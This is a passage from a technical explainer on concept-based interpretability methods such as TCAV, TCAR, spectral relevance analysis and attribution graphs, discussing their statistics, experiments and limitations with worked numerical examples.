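Any set of pictures yields a CAV, even if the pictures have nothing in common, and a meaningless CAV can produce a fairly high score. Among the five photographs above, the gradients of 2 and 3 point in exactly opposite directions, as do those of 4 and 5, so almost any direction gives one positive sensitivity in each pair. The score is then 0.6 if the sensitivity of photograph 1 is positive and 0.4 if it is negative. A random direction is equally likely to give either score, so a single score of 0.6 is no evidence about whether stripes matter to the class.

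Kim and colleagues guard against this by repeating the procedure with new random pictures, typically 500 times, and testing whether the average score differs from 0.5. They use a two-sided t-test, which divides the gap between the average and 0.5 by the standard error of the average. They also halve the threshold for significance, a Bonferroni correction for two hypotheses. The test removed some misleading results, such as a high score for the concept "dotted" in the zebra class at one layer of GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier.

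Current practice varies. *E-TCAV* (2026) uses 30 CAVs for each concept and a significance threshold of 0.05. Nicolson and colleagues also train 30, but they compare the scores with those of CAVs trained only on random pictures and require p < 0.01. Kim and colleagues describe the same comparison in the slides for their conference talk. Comparing with random CAVs seems safer, because the scores of random directions are not guaranteed to average exactly 0.5 at a given layer.

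A statistically significant result can be trivial. Suppose that 500 runs give an average score of 0.52 with a standard deviation of 0.1. The standard error is about 0.0045, so the average is more than four standard errors above 0.5 and is clearly significant, even though the sensitivity is positive for barely more than half of the photographs. Any report of the result should therefore include the average score as well as the p-value.

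The repeated runs also vary only the random pictures, while the concept pictures and the network stay the same. *Can We Trust Concept Based ECG Explanations* tested the effect of changing the network, using a model that detects atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, from electrocardiograms. Some significant effects reversed direction when the same architecture was trained again from a different random start. Of nine combinations of concept and layer depth, three gave consistent results across five trained networks, two were inconclusive and four showed signs of instability. The retrained networks may have used the concepts differently, so this isn't necessarily a fault in TCAV. Either way, a score describes one trained network and is weak evidence about the architecture or the task.

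Scores can vary between runs even when the network and the concept pictures are fixed. Wenkmann and Garreau warn that a user may get 0.7 in one run and 0.5 in another. They proved that the variance of a CAV is inversely proportional to the number of random pictures. But in most of their experiments the variance of the score stopped falling. They attribute this to photographs with a sensitivity at or near zero. If the true sensitivity is exactly zero, the sign of the measured sensitivity is random, however precise the CAV becomes. These random signs don't cancel out across the class, because every photograph in a run shares the same CAV.

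Their remedy is to divide a fixed stock of random pictures among several runs and average the scores. Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026), in *α-TCAV*, object that smaller sets make each CAV noisier, which pulls the average towards 0.5. They train one CAV on all the pictures and replace the yes-or-no count with a graded vote:

Φ(s(x)/τ(x)).

Here τ(x) is the standard error of the sensitivity for that photograph, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which converts its input to a number between 0 and 1. A photograph with a sensitivity of −0.2 and a standard error of 0.2 contributes Φ(−1), or about 0.16, instead of 0. If the errors are normally distributed and positive and negative values were equally likely beforehand, the contribution is the probability that the true sensitivity is positive. With a different scaling, the graded vote matches the average of the multi-run method with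 roughly a third less variance.

Wenkmann and Garreau disagree with Schnoor and colleagues less than it seems. Wenkmann and Garreau compared several runs with a single large one under the ordinary count, and their advice still holds for anyone who uses that count. Schnoor and colleagues change the count, which requires estimating how uncertain the CAV is. Their vote still doesn't measure the size of an effect, since a tiny sensitivity gets a vote close to 1 if its standard error is even smaller.

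### Comparing related concepts

Some concepts have similar CAVs. Pictures of brown hair and of black hair both differ from random pictures mainly in showing hair, so both CAVs largely represent hair, and scoring them separately would reveal little about colour. Kim and colleagues instead train the classifier on one concept against the other, which produces a relative CAV. With several related concepts, they train it on each one against the rest. For stripes, the counterexamples could be pictures of dots and mesh patterns.

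A relative score answers a different question from an ordinary one, which is easiest to see with the difference of means. Subtracting the average dotted activations from the average striped ones gives the same vector as subtracting the "dotted" CAV from the "striped" CAV, before scaling. The sensitivities subtract in the same way:

s_relative(x) = s_striped(x) − s_dotted(x).

If stripes lower the logit at a rate of 0.1 and dots lower it at a rate of 0.4, the relative sensitivity is −0.1 − (−0.4) = +0.3. A high relative score for stripes can therefore mean only that dots lower the logit more. Because the score compares patterns, readers need to know what stripes were compared with.

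Relative scores are useful for ranking concepts. *A High-Resolution Landscape Dataset for Concept-Based XAI* computes these scores 500 times and counts how often each landscape concept scores higher than each of the others, separately for the presence and the absence of a species.

### The caption experiment

To check whether TCAV's results were correct, Kim and colleagues needed networks whose classifications depended on known features. They used photographs from three classes (zebras, cabs and cucumbers) and printed a caption at the bottom of each. A network could then learn to recognise a cab from the picture, from the word "cab", or from both.

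The experiment used four networks, each trained on a different version of the data. The versions differed in how often a random word, such as "rabbit", replaced the correct caption. At a noise level of 0%, every caption was correct. At 30%, each photograph had a 30% chance of having its caption replaced. The higher the noise, the less the caption helps a network classify the photograph.

To get the ground truth, they tested each network on photographs without captions. If accuracy stayed high, the network must have learned to use the picture, whereas a drop meant it had depended on the caption. They then trained one CAV for the picture, using photographs of the class, and one for the caption, using captioned images with all the pixels outside the caption shuffled.

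The TCAV scores followed the ground truth closely. For cabs, all four networks did well without captions, and the picture scored higher than the caption at every noise level. For cucumbers, the networks relied sometimes on the caption and sometimes on the picture. As the noise increased, accuracy on uncaptioned cucumbers and the score for the picture both rose.

The ground truth is only approximate, as Kim and colleagues acknowledge. High accuracy on uncaptioned cabs proves that a network can use the picture, but the same network might still rely on the caption whenever there is one. A photograph of a cab with the caption "cucumber" would test this directly. A CAV learned from photographs of cabs is also likely to raise the cab logit in any competent network, which gives the picture concept an advantage. The results for cucumbers are better evidence because the score rose and fell with the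 network's behaviour.

Kim and colleagues then asked whether people could get the same information from saliency maps. They showed 50 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, maps from the networks trained with 0% and 100% noise. Each worker saw maps from only one network and did six tasks, one for each pairing of the three classes with two saliency methods, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad. In each task, the worker looked at four photographs with their maps, rated the importance of the picture and of the caption on ten-point scales, and rated their own confidence on a five-point scale.

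The saliency maps correctly conveyed which of the two concepts was more important only 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In more than half of the conditions, the workers either saw no significant difference or picked the wrong concept. For example, they wrongly thought the caption mattered more for cabs in the network trained without noise. They were about as likely to be very confident when wrong as when right. Whenever one saliency method led them to the correct answer, the other did not.

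The experiment is good evidence that people could not get the answer from these saliency maps, but it doesn't show that people understand networks better with TCAV, because no participant saw TCAV results. It compares a computed score with people's interpretation of a saliency map. A fair comparison would give a second group the scores and ask them the same questions, and some of them might well misread 0.8 as "80% of the decision". The experiment also favored TCAV because its user had already narrowed the possibilities to "picture" and "caption" and supplied examples of each.

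### Diabetic retinopathy

Kim and colleagues also applied TCAV to a medical network without building in a known answer. The network graded photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, a treatable eye disease that can cause blindness, from level 0 (no disease) to level 4 (most severe). The concepts were signs that doctors look for.

For level 4, on which the network was accurate, the scores agreed with medical practice. They were high for scars from laser treatment, bleeding in front of the retina and the growth of new blood vessels. The score was low for venous beading (veins swelling at intervals), which the doctor did not count as a sign of that level.

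The results for level 1 were more mixed. Microaneurysms, tiny bulges in the blood vessels, had a high score, as they should, but so did another finding, labelled HMA, which is more common at level 2. The network often graded level 1 eyes as level 2, and Kim and colleagues suggest that the scores help explain this error. The doctor who reviewed the results said she would like to tell the model to give HMA less importance for level 1.

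Kim and colleagues do not report any change to the network based on the expert's advice, so it is unknown whether giving HMA less weight would have reduced the errors. The scores don't fully explain the errors either. A high score for level 1 means that a step towards HMA raises the level 1 logit, which on its own would make a grade of 1 more likely. HMA would move a prediction from level 1 to level 2 only if it raised the level 2 logit by more. Testing this requires the derivative of the level 2 logit minus the level 1 logit.

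A later study, *Looking into Concept Explanation Methods for Diabetic Retinopathy Classification* (2024), found a similar mixture with another network. Microaneurysms were the most important concept for level 1, both with TCAV and with a concept bottleneck model, which passes every prediction through a layer of concept values. In one case, TCAV also gave its highest rank to IRMA, an abnormality of the small vessels that doctors associate mainly with level 3. The study left feedback from eye specialists for future work. Agreement with medical knowledge makes these explanations plausible, but the scores that disagree with it may be more faithful to how the network makes its predictions.

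### What a high score leaves open

A TCAV score describes what a small step along the CAV would do from the current activations. It does not show whether the concept is present, and one can compute it for "striped" on photographs that contain no stripes. The derivative can also be zero for a zebra whose stripes were decisive, because of saturation. Since the score counts only positive values, a concept with no effect on any photograph scores 0, just like one that lowers the logit every time. Schnoor and colleagues count this among the weaknesses of the original definition.

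A high score does not prove that the concept causes the prediction. Kim and colleagues found that "female" was highly relevant to the class "apron" in a widely used ImageNet network. This means that, for most photographs of aprons, a step along the direction that separates pictures of women from other pictures raised the apron logit. It does not show that the network would miss an apron on a man. The direction may reflect other properties that occur with the concept in the example pictures, which *ICON decomposition* (2026) lists among the known problems of CAV scores. The step may also lead to a combination of activations that no photograph would produce.

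To establish whether a concept matters to a class, one has to change the photographs and compare the logits. Testing whether gender matters to the apron class would mean using matched pictures of men and women wearing the same apron. Testing whether stripes matter to the zebra class would mean repainting the animals brown while keeping their outline. TCAV is an easy way to decide which of these experiments to run, since it needs only example pictures and gradients.

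### Concepts that are not directions

Everything so far assumes that a concept corresponds to one direction in the activations. Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022), in *Concept Activation Regions*, point out that training does not require a network to arrange concepts this way. The network has to separate the classes, and it can do so even if examples of a concept that several classes share are scattered across the activation space.

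A CAV cannot represent every distinction present in a layer's activations. Suppose that a layer has two activations, x and y, and that photographs of four animals cluster around four points: zebras at (1, 1), tigers at (−1, −1), lions at (1, −1) and cows at (−1, 1). Weighted sums tell the classes apart. For example, x + y is largest for zebras and x − y is largest for lions. The layer also distinguishes striped animals from plain ones, but a CAV cannot represent this distinction. The striped animals occupy two opposite corners of a square and the plain ones occupy the other two, so no straight line can separate them. The difference of means gives no direction either, because both groups average (0, 0).

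Crabbé and van der Schaar replace the direction with a concept activation region, the part of the activation space in which examples of the concept predominate. They start from a kernel κ, a function that is large when two points are close together, and define the density of the concept at a point h as

ρ(h) = average of κ(h, p) over the positive examples p − average of κ(h, n) over the negative examples n.

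With the kernel κ(h, h′) = exp(−‖h − h′‖²/2) and one example at each corner, the density at the zebra corner is (1 + 0.018)/2 − (0.135 + 0.135)/2, or about 0.37. By symmetry, it is also 0.37 at the tiger corner and −0.37 at the lion and cow corners. In practice, a support vector classifier draws the region's boundary, because it uses only some of the examples and is faster to evaluate. Computing regions can still be slow. Wenkmann and Garreau found that the computing time grows with the square of the number of random pictures, while for CAVs it grows in proportion to that number.

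In tests with handwritten digits, heartbeats and birds, the regions identified concepts in new examples substantially more accurately than linear classifiers did. The advantage was greatest in the deeper layers. This is a weakness of CAVs. If a linear classifier has low accuracy, the user should try a region before concluding that the network has not learned the concept.

TCAR, the class-wide score based on these regions, is the share of a class's examples whose activations fall inside the concept's region. Crabbé and van der Schaar compared it with the share of examples in which human annotators marked the concept as present. TCAR's correlation with the annotators' share was 1.00 for digits, 0.99 for heartbeats and 0.86 for birds, while TCAV's was 0.60, 0.74 and 0.52. They conclude that TCAR reflects the association between classes and concepts more faithfully than TCAV does.

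That conclusion is right about the presence of concepts, but the comparison suits TCAR much better than TCAV. TCAR's computation stops at the chosen layer and never uses the logit or its gradient, so the TCAR score for zebras would stay the same even if the rest of the network ignored stripes completely. TCAV was meant to detect sensitivity, which the annotators' labels do not measure. For example, Crabbé and van der Schaar count it as an error that TCAV linked yellow wings to the American crow, a black bird. The CAV may well have been poor, but the network may also have been oddly sensitive to yellow, and we can't tell which from labels on photographs.

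TCAR is most useful for testing whether a network has rediscovered something people already know. Crabbé and van der Schaar trained a network to predict deaths from prostate cancer, using records of 171,942 men. The inputs included the two scores from which doctors calculate a five-point grade of how likely the cancer is to spread, but not the grade itself. Classifiers could identify the grade from the network's activations with 90% to 100% accuracy, and the higher grades overlapped more with predicted deaths. These classifiers were linear, so a direction would have been enough for this network. Crabbé and van der Schaar also describe how to extend CAVs to non-linear boundaries for users who want to know about sensitivity.

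## Moving between single predictions and class-wide patterns

A TCAV score of 0.9 for stripes means that shifting the network's activations slightly in the "striped" direction raises the zebra logit for nine out of ten zebra photographs. The score doesn't show whether this is true of a particular photograph.

### Two claims that do not imply each other

Let e(x) be the influence of a concept on photograph x, defined as the original class logit minus the logit after removing only the concept. A claim about one input concerns a single value of e(x). For example, stripes raise the zebra logit in a photograph if e(x) is positive. A claim about a whole class concerns many values, so it has no definite meaning until someone specifies which inputs it covers and how to summarise their values of e(x), since different summaries can support different conclusions.

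| Influence in ten images | Share positive | Mean | Mean size, ignoring signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine at +0.1, one at −5 | 90% | −0.41 | 0.59 |
| Five at +1, five at −1 | 50% | 0 | 1 |

In the top row, the concept supports the class in nine images and opposes it in one, but the effect in that one image is large enough to make the mean negative. The mean and the count of signs are both correct summaries, but the mean has the wrong sign for the nine images, and the count hides how much the concept matters in the remaining one. In the bottom row, the concept moves every logit by a full point, but the increases and decreases balance, so both summaries show no effect.

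A class-wide pattern also can't be inferred from a single prediction, since an image with an influence of +0.1 could belong to a class with almost any mean influence. Only a claim about every input in a class applies to each one, and testing a sample can't establish that claim for the untested inputs.

Moving from a single prediction to a class-wide pattern is not a problem for a linear model, because its weights are the same for every input. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, illustrate this with models that distinguish iris species. The linear model used sepal width for every flower, while a non-linear one used different combinations of width and length for different flowers.

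The choice of inputs can matter as much as the choice of summary. Suppose pews appear in a fifth of all church photographs and contribute 0.5 to the output wherever they appear. Their average contribution is 0.5 over the photographs with pews but 0.1 over all church photographs. De Santis and colleagues average only over images that contain the concept, so that the concept's frequency doesn't affect the score. Elisha and colleagues average over every image of the class. A reader who compares the two scores without knowing this could think a concept has little effect where it appears when it is only rare.

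### From heatmaps to a class

Averaging the heatmaps of a class works for aligned medical images but fails for most photographs, because the same pixel shows different things in different pictures. Lapuschkin and colleagues describe a network that recognised some ships by the wheelhouse and others by the sails or the bow. The average heatmap marked only the centre of the image, where ships usually are.

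Their alternative is to sort the heatmaps into groups. They make the heatmaps with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which starts from the class score and distributes it backwards through the network, one layer at a time. Each neuron's share goes to its inputs in proportion to what they contributed. If a neuron has a relevance of 6 and its two inputs contributed 2 and 1 to its activation, the inputs get 4 and 2. The sorting procedure, spectral relevance analysis, then has four steps:

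1. Compute a heatmap for every image of the class.
2. Shrink the heatmaps to the same small size.
3. Link similar heatmaps and look for groups with few links between them.
4. Estimate the number of groups from the eigenvalues of a matrix that describes the links. If the heatmaps fell into k completely separate groups, k eigenvalues would be zero, so a jump after the k-th one suggests k groups.

A person then looks at examples from each group to work out what they have in common. The horse pictures in PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 photographs, fell into four groups. In one, the classifier relied on a horse and rider, and in another on hurdles and other riding equipment. In the remaining two, it relied on a source tag, a line of text in the corner of about a fifth of the horse pictures. One of these two groups held upright pictures and the other wide ones, presumably because the tag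 ends up in a different place once the heatmaps have the same shape. The procedure groups heatmaps by where the relevance lies, so it can split one strategy into two groups.

Lapuschkin and colleagues confirmed the finding by editing photographs. Cutting out the tag greatly lowered the "horse" score, and pasting a tag onto a picture of a Ferrari changed the prediction from car to horse.

The classifier that relied on the tag was a Fisher vector model, an older method based on statistics of small image patches. A neural network trained on the same pictures relied on the horse and rider instead, and its output hardly changed when the tag was removed. But sorting the heatmaps exposed a different fault in the network. It recognised some aeroplanes by the strips that the software adds at the edges to make pictures square. In aeroplane pictures, these strips were usually plain blue. The researchers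 had missed this when they inspected heatmaps for all 20 classes by hand.

### From concepts to one photograph

TCAV already computes a sensitivity for each photograph, but this is only the slope at one point. Schrouff, Baur and colleagues (2021), in *Best of both worlds*, note that a concept with a high sensitivity might raise a probability from 0.1 to 0.9 or merely from 0.90 to 0.92. They therefore combine the CAV with Integrated Gradients. If a is the photograph's activation vector, a′ a baseline and v the CAV, their score for the output S is

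ICS(x) = ((a − a′) · v) × ∫₀¹ ∂S(a′ + α(a − a′))/∂v dα.

The score multiplies how much further the photograph lies along the CAV than the baseline does by the average sensitivity on the path between them. If a zebra lies 2 units further along the "striped" direction and the average sensitivity is 0.3, the score is 0.6. A muddy zebra that lies only 0.2 units further scores 0.06 at the same sensitivity.

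The score is especially easy to interpret when the baseline is a′ = a − λv, which is λ units back along the CAV. The formula then reduces to S(a) − S(a′), the change in output from removing that much of the concept, although there may be no real photograph that produces the altered activations.

Schrouff and colleagues tested the new score on a network that tells vertical bars from horizontal ones and ignores whether they are red or green. Ordinary TCAV found colour significant at two of the three layers. The new score was close to zero for colour, about +50% for orientation in images of vertical bars, and about −50% for orientation in images of horizontal ones. The average orientation score over equal numbers of each would be zero, as in the bottom row of the table, even though orientation is the only property the network uses.

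They also asked 78 machine-learning researchers and practitioners to predict whether a network would label each of 40 images "zebra". Accuracy was 69% with no explanation, 65% with class-wide concept scores, and 82% with both class-wide and single-image scores. The task favoured single-image scores, since every question was about one image and many images were borderline cases. On the 11 images the network got wrong, the improvement was small and not statistically significant.

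The single-image scores may also have revealed the network's prediction. Every concept scored zero for an animal that was half donkey and half zebra, which the network did not classify as a zebra. In a two-class network with a neutral baseline, the formula for the last layer gives every concept a score with the same sign as the prediction. A participant could use this to guess the output without learning why the network produced it.

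#### Where the concept is and how much it adds

The method of De Santis and colleagues, Visual-TCAV, produces a location as well as a number. It averages the CAV over positions to get one weight p_i for each feature map F_i. The concept map is

M = ReLU(Σ p_i F_i),

rescaled to run from 0 to 1 by comparison with the user's example pictures. This is like a Grad-CAM map, except that the weights come from the concept instead of the class, so the map looks the same whichever class one asks about.

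To compute the concept attribution, the method applies Integrated Gradients to the feature maps, with an all-zero baseline. It keeps the positive values and scales them so that they sum to 1 for the class whose logit rises most above the baseline. It then multiplies each value by the concept's weight for that feature map and by the concept map's value at that position, and sums the results.

Suppose a layer has two feature maps and two positions, flank and grass. The scaled values are 0.5 and 0.1 at the flank, and 0.1 and 0.3 at the grass. The weights for "striped" are 1 and 0.2, and the concept map is 1 at the flank and 0 at the grass, so the attribution is 0.5 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.52.

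In one photograph, a network mistook an ox for a dalmatian, and the concept "spotted" accounted for more than half of the dalmatian logit. Concepts like "car" and "wheel" overlap, so their attributions may count the same evidence twice and don't divide a prediction into separate parts. The method also discards negative values, so it can't show that a concept counted against a class.

De Santis and colleagues checked the attributions with a stricter version of Kim and colleagues' caption experiment. They trained networks on pictures of zebras, taxis and cucumbers, with a coloured letter on none, some or all of the pictures, and tested them on pictures with the wrong letter. A network that relies on the letter will fail this test even if it could have recognised the object. The attributions for objects and letters broadly followed the changes in accuracy, while TCAV scores often stayed high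 for both.

The network trained with letters on every picture learned to classify any picture without a "C" or a "T" as a zebra, so the attribution for the "Z" was correctly close to zero. A user who tested only the "Z" would not have discovered this rule.

#### Following one channel through the network

Achtibat and colleagues start from the network's own channels, so the user doesn't need to supply example pictures. Their method, concept relevance propagation, runs the backward pass of layer-wise relevance propagation but blocks every channel of a chosen layer except one. The heatmap shows where that channel contributed to the prediction, and the sum of its values shows how much.

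To find out what a channel represents, researchers collect the images in which it had the highest relevance for a class. They use relevance instead of activation because a channel can be active without supporting the prediction. In one network, four channels responded to buttons on both remote controls and laptops, but the two for round buttons counted in favour of "remote control" and against "laptop".

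The method can also reveal a pattern across classes, starting from one photograph. In a photograph of a safe, the heatmap highlighted a watermark. Achtibat and colleagues identified the channels behind it and searched for other images in which one of them was highly relevant. They found similar watermarks on pictures of whistles, mops, screws and can openers. The same channel also helped the network recognise a puma's whiskers and a spider's web, so deleting it could have damaged legitimate predictions. Switching off the 20 most relevant channels showed that the watermark helped the network recognise the safe but was not decisive.

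#### Combining several concepts in one map

ConEx, the method of Elisha and colleagues, multiplies a concept map by LRP relevance, so a region scores highly only if the concept is present and the region supports the class. It then weights each concept by the relative fall in the class probability p when the concept's region is set to zero:

w = (p(x) − p(x without the region)) / p(x).

If blanking out a concept's region lowers the probability of "zebra" from 0.8 to 0.2, the concept's weight is the fractional drop, 0.75. The final heatmap is the weighted sum over all concepts for the class. However, each weight reflects everything in the blanked-out region. Blanking out a zebra's stripes also blanks out its flank, so the experiment can't separate the effect of "striped" from that of "horse-shaped body".

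In a user study of ConEx, 58 people saw an image with one concept highlighted and chose the best match from five candidate concepts of the same class. They were right 72% of the time with ConEx, compared with 58% for ACE and 34% for MCD, two methods that discover concepts automatically. This shows that people could recognise ConEx's concepts more easily, but not that they understood the network better. The study did not include ordinary saliency maps. The heatmaps are available only for convolutional networks, because in vision transformers image patches exchange information throughout the network, so a patch's activations no longer describe only that patch.

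### Sets of concepts that keep or change a prediction

Testing concepts one at a time can miss those that substitute for each other. For example, a network might predict "zebra" whenever it detects stripes together with either a mane or savannah. If an image contains all three, removing only the mane or only the savannah leaves the prediction unchanged, but removing both changes it.

Canizales and colleagues look for two kinds of minimal concept set in such cases, where "minimal" means that no concept can be dropped from the set. An abductive explanation is a minimal set that is enough to keep the prediction when all other concepts are erased. A contrastive explanation is a minimal set whose removal changes the prediction. In the example, the abductive explanations are {stripes, mane} and {stripes, savannah}, and the contrastive ones are {stripes} and {mane, savannah}. Every abductive set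 shares at least one concept with every contrastive set, and one of the search algorithms uses this to find both kinds together.

The concepts come from a fixed list of 150 to 300 words. CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, turns each word into a direction, and a linear mapping connects CLIP's activations to the classifier's. The procedure erases concepts in CLIP's space, maps the result back to the classifier's activations and runs the rest of the classifier.

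Strictly, a set is sufficient only if the prediction stays the same whichever of the remaining concepts are restored. With 20 remaining concepts, testing this would take 2²⁰, or about a million, checks. The method needs only one because it assumes that restoring an erased concept never moves the classifier away from its original prediction. This assumption can fail. For example, a classifier might predict "zebra" from "striped" alone, "horse" once "horse-shaped" is restored, and "zebra" again once "mane" is restored too. The method would then wrongly count "striped" as sufficient.

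To explain a whole behaviour, such as a network's misclassification of trucks, Canizales and colleagues compute the sets for each image and count how many images each set applies to. One algorithm also tests every set found for one image on all the others. Unlike an average, the count keeps minority patterns visible. If one set explains 70% of the errors and another explains the remaining 30%, both appear in the result.

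In most of the behaviours tested, ten or fewer sets of concepts were enough to cover every image, and sets of one or two concepts usually covered more images than larger ones. Needing so few sets is less impressive than it sounds, because the search can find hundreds or thousands of sets for a single image and the ten are chosen afterwards. More reassuringly, when the researchers split the images in half, the most frequent sets were largely the same in both halves.

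Some of the sets are strange. "Fairy" or "coal" alone was enough for the network to classify a satellite image as annual crops. The network may rely on something odd, or the directions may not match their names. Two of the three erasure procedures also leave in place information that the list doesn't describe, so a "sufficient" concept may be sufficient only in combination with that information.

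### Attribution graphs for language models

For language models, the nearest equivalent of a concept explanation of one photograph is an attribution graph, which traces how learned concepts lead from one prompt to one output. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. They had the model complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it answered "Austin".

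The researchers first train a second network to imitate parts of the model using 30 million learned concepts, of which only a few are active at a time. The active concepts become the nodes of the graph. The strength of the link from concept s to concept t is

A = a_s × w,

where a_s is the activation of s and w is the weight between the two. Adding up the links into t gives its total input. The researchers then remove the weakest links and group related concepts by hand. For the Dallas prompt, the graph ran from "Dallas" to "Texas", and from "Texas" and "capital" to "say Austin", alongside a more direct route from "Dallas" to the answer.

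The graph describes the imitation, so it was tested on the model itself. Suppressing the "Dallas" concepts made the model name other state capitals. Replacing the "Texas" concepts with "California" concepts, found with a prompt about Oakland, changed the answer to "Sacramento". So at least these two prompts seem to share an intermediate step.

The graph is built for a single prompt. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) corrects the imitation's errors separately for each prompt and takes as given the attention patterns, which determine how information moves between words. Both the errors and the patterns differ between prompts. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) later added explanations of the attention patterns to the graphs.

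Lindsey and colleagues call their examples "existence proofs" that a mechanism operates in certain contexts. They suspect that it operates in others too, but say they can't guarantee it. They got satisfying insight from their graphs for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published examples come from that quarter.

Studying the imitation model's weights directly can support more general claims, because the weights are the same for every prompt. Ameisen and colleagues did this successfully for the addition of small numbers, but found that the weights were often harder to interpret than the graphs of individual prompts. Many concepts share the same activations, which creates weights between concepts that have no useful connection.

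Researchers can also trace the circuits for many prompts and sort them, much as Lapuschkin and colleagues sorted heatmaps. *Finding Highly Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) does this for sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", which a model should complete with "Mary". In three language models, the circuits differed systematically with the prompt's structure and fell into groups. A circuit traced for one wording may therefore poorly describe how the model handles another, even when the task and the answer are the same.

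### Choosing the scope for a purpose

Someone who contests one decision needs an explanation of that decision. A high class-wide score for bleeding doesn't explain why a network graded a patient's retinal photograph as severely diseased if the photograph shows no bleeding. A contrastive explanation is the most useful kind here, because it identifies the findings whose removal would change the grade. It remains a hypothesis until someone edits those findings out of the photograph and runs the network again.

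An investigation of an error should begin with the single case and then widen. For the ox that a network misclassified as a dalmatian, the concept attribution suggests that spots caused the error. The next step is to collect photographs of other spotted cattle, spotted horses and plain oxen, and check whether the network labels the spotted animals as dalmatians more often than the plain ones. If it doesn't, retraining the network to rely less on spots would be a mistake.

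An auditor checking whether a network recognises a class using a forbidden feature, such as gender for aprons, needs to test many cases. The feature may raise the logit for some people and lower it for others, and these effects can cancel out in an average. The auditor should therefore report the size of the effects without their signs and examine the largest ones individually. For basketball pictures, Schrouff and colleagues could not distinguish single-image scores for gender and race from chance, but they warned that this did not prove the network unbiased.

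One confirmed case shows that a forbidden dependence exists, but even a large sample may contain no examples of a rare one. If the dependence affects 1% of inputs, a random sample of 100 has a 37% chance of containing no affected inputs, and a sample of 300 has a 5% chance. An auditor who suspects a particular trigger should therefore search for inputs that contain it, as Achtibat and colleagues did with the watermark.

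## How the choice of concept list changes the explanation

An auditor who suspects a particular trigger can add it to the concept list and test it, but a trigger that nobody suspects stays off the list. The explanation then attributes the trigger's effect to a listed concept if the two have similar activations, and otherwise omits the effect.

### Credit for a concept that plays no part

Suppose a network's zebra logit depends only on whether the background is grassy. In a layer with two activations, "grassy background" is the direction (1, 0), and the gradient of the zebra logit is (2, 0) for every photograph. The user's concept list includes "striped" but not "grassy background". The user computes the CAVs from a probe set of labelled pictures, in which most of the striped animals stand on grass. The "striped" CAV therefore points partly towards grass, at (0.6, 0.8). Both directions have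 length 1, so their cosine, which measures alignment from −1 to 1, is 1 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 = 0.6.

The sensitivity to stripes is

(2, 0) · (0.6, 0.8) = 1.2,

which is 0.6 times the length of the gradient. It is positive for every photograph, so stripes get a TCAV score of 1 although they play no part in the prediction. Repeating the procedure with new random pictures is unlikely to reveal the mistake, because every run uses the same striped animals on the same grass. If the user had listed only "spotted", with a CAV of (0, 1), the sensitivity would have been 0 and the dependence on grass would have stayed invisible.

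Adding "grassy background" to the list helps only a little, because the TCAV score doesn't separate it from stripes. Its sensitivity is 2, compared with 1.2 for stripes, but the score counts only signs, so both concepts score 1. One way to separate them is to find the combination of CAVs that reproduces the gradient. Here that is 2 × (1, 0) + 0 × (0.6, 0.8), which gives stripes a weight of 0. If "striped" is the only concept on the list, the closest fit is 1.2 × (0.6, 0.8), which gives stripes a weight of 1.2.

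Nicolson and colleagues call such CAVs entangled, and produced the effect in networks trained on artificial images of coloured, textured shapes. The first network's training images contained every combination of colour, shape and texture equally often. In the second network's images, triangles were the only red shapes. The class "striped triangles" depended only on texture and shape in both sets of images, yet "red" got a high TCAV score in the second network.

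That network correctly classified all 2,374 test images with striped triangles, so Nicolson and colleagues think it unlikely that it used colour. This inference is weaker than it looks, because red was real evidence of a triangle in the training images, and a network can use red even if it doesn't need it to classify correctly. The TCAV score would be high whether or not the network used colour, so it can't show which is true.

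They recommend computing the cosine between every pair of CAVs and comparing the results with the expected relations. The cosine between "red" and "triangle" rose as the two occurred together more often. CAVs for colours that exclude each other tended to have negative cosines, so the "red" CAV also stood for "not blue" and "not green".

### The same word with different pictures

A CAV's direction depends on the pictures used to compute it, so the same concept can have different CAVs. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, used two probe sets to explain one network that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene. The probe sets were ADE20k, with 19,733 images, and Pascal, with 10,103.

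Their first method was a regression that predicts the network's output from the concept labels, with a penalty that favours short explanations. These are some of the concepts with the largest weights:

| Scene | With ADE20k | With Pascal |
|---|---|---|
| Hockey arena | grandstand, goal, ice rink, scoreboard | plaything, road |
| Cornfield | field, plant, sky, streetlight | tyre, sky, dog, water, signboard |
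| Bedroom | bed, cup, tapestry, lamp, blind | bed, frame, wood, sofa, bedclothes |

The network may respond to ice, but the right-hand column doesn't show this. An explanation can't mention ice rinks if none are labelled in the probe set, so the regression assigns the weight to the remaining labels.

The second method, NetDissect, names individual neurons after the concepts that activate them. Of 123 neurons, 60 got very different names when the probe set was ADE20k than when it was Pascal. One was named "pool table" with ADE20k and "horse" with Pascal.

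For TCAV, Ramaswamy and colleagues computed CAVs for 32 concepts that were reasonably common in the combined data. The two CAVs for the same concept had an average cosine below 0.1, although both usually detected the concept well. Both can be accurate because a layer with hundreds of activations has room for many nearly perpendicular directions that each separate pictures with a ceiling from pictures without one. But the sensitivity depends on the direction, so two equally accurate CAVs can lead to different conclusions about whether ceilings matter. The study compared the CAVs but not the resulting TCAV scores, so it is unknown how often a conclusion about a class would have changed.

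Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect the cause is that the probe sets differ in content. Dogs, for example, appear in 12% of Pascal images but 0.5% of ADE20k images. They advise choosing a probe set that resembles the network's training data, but admit that this is hard because few large collections have concept labels.

### Layers, positions and counterexamples

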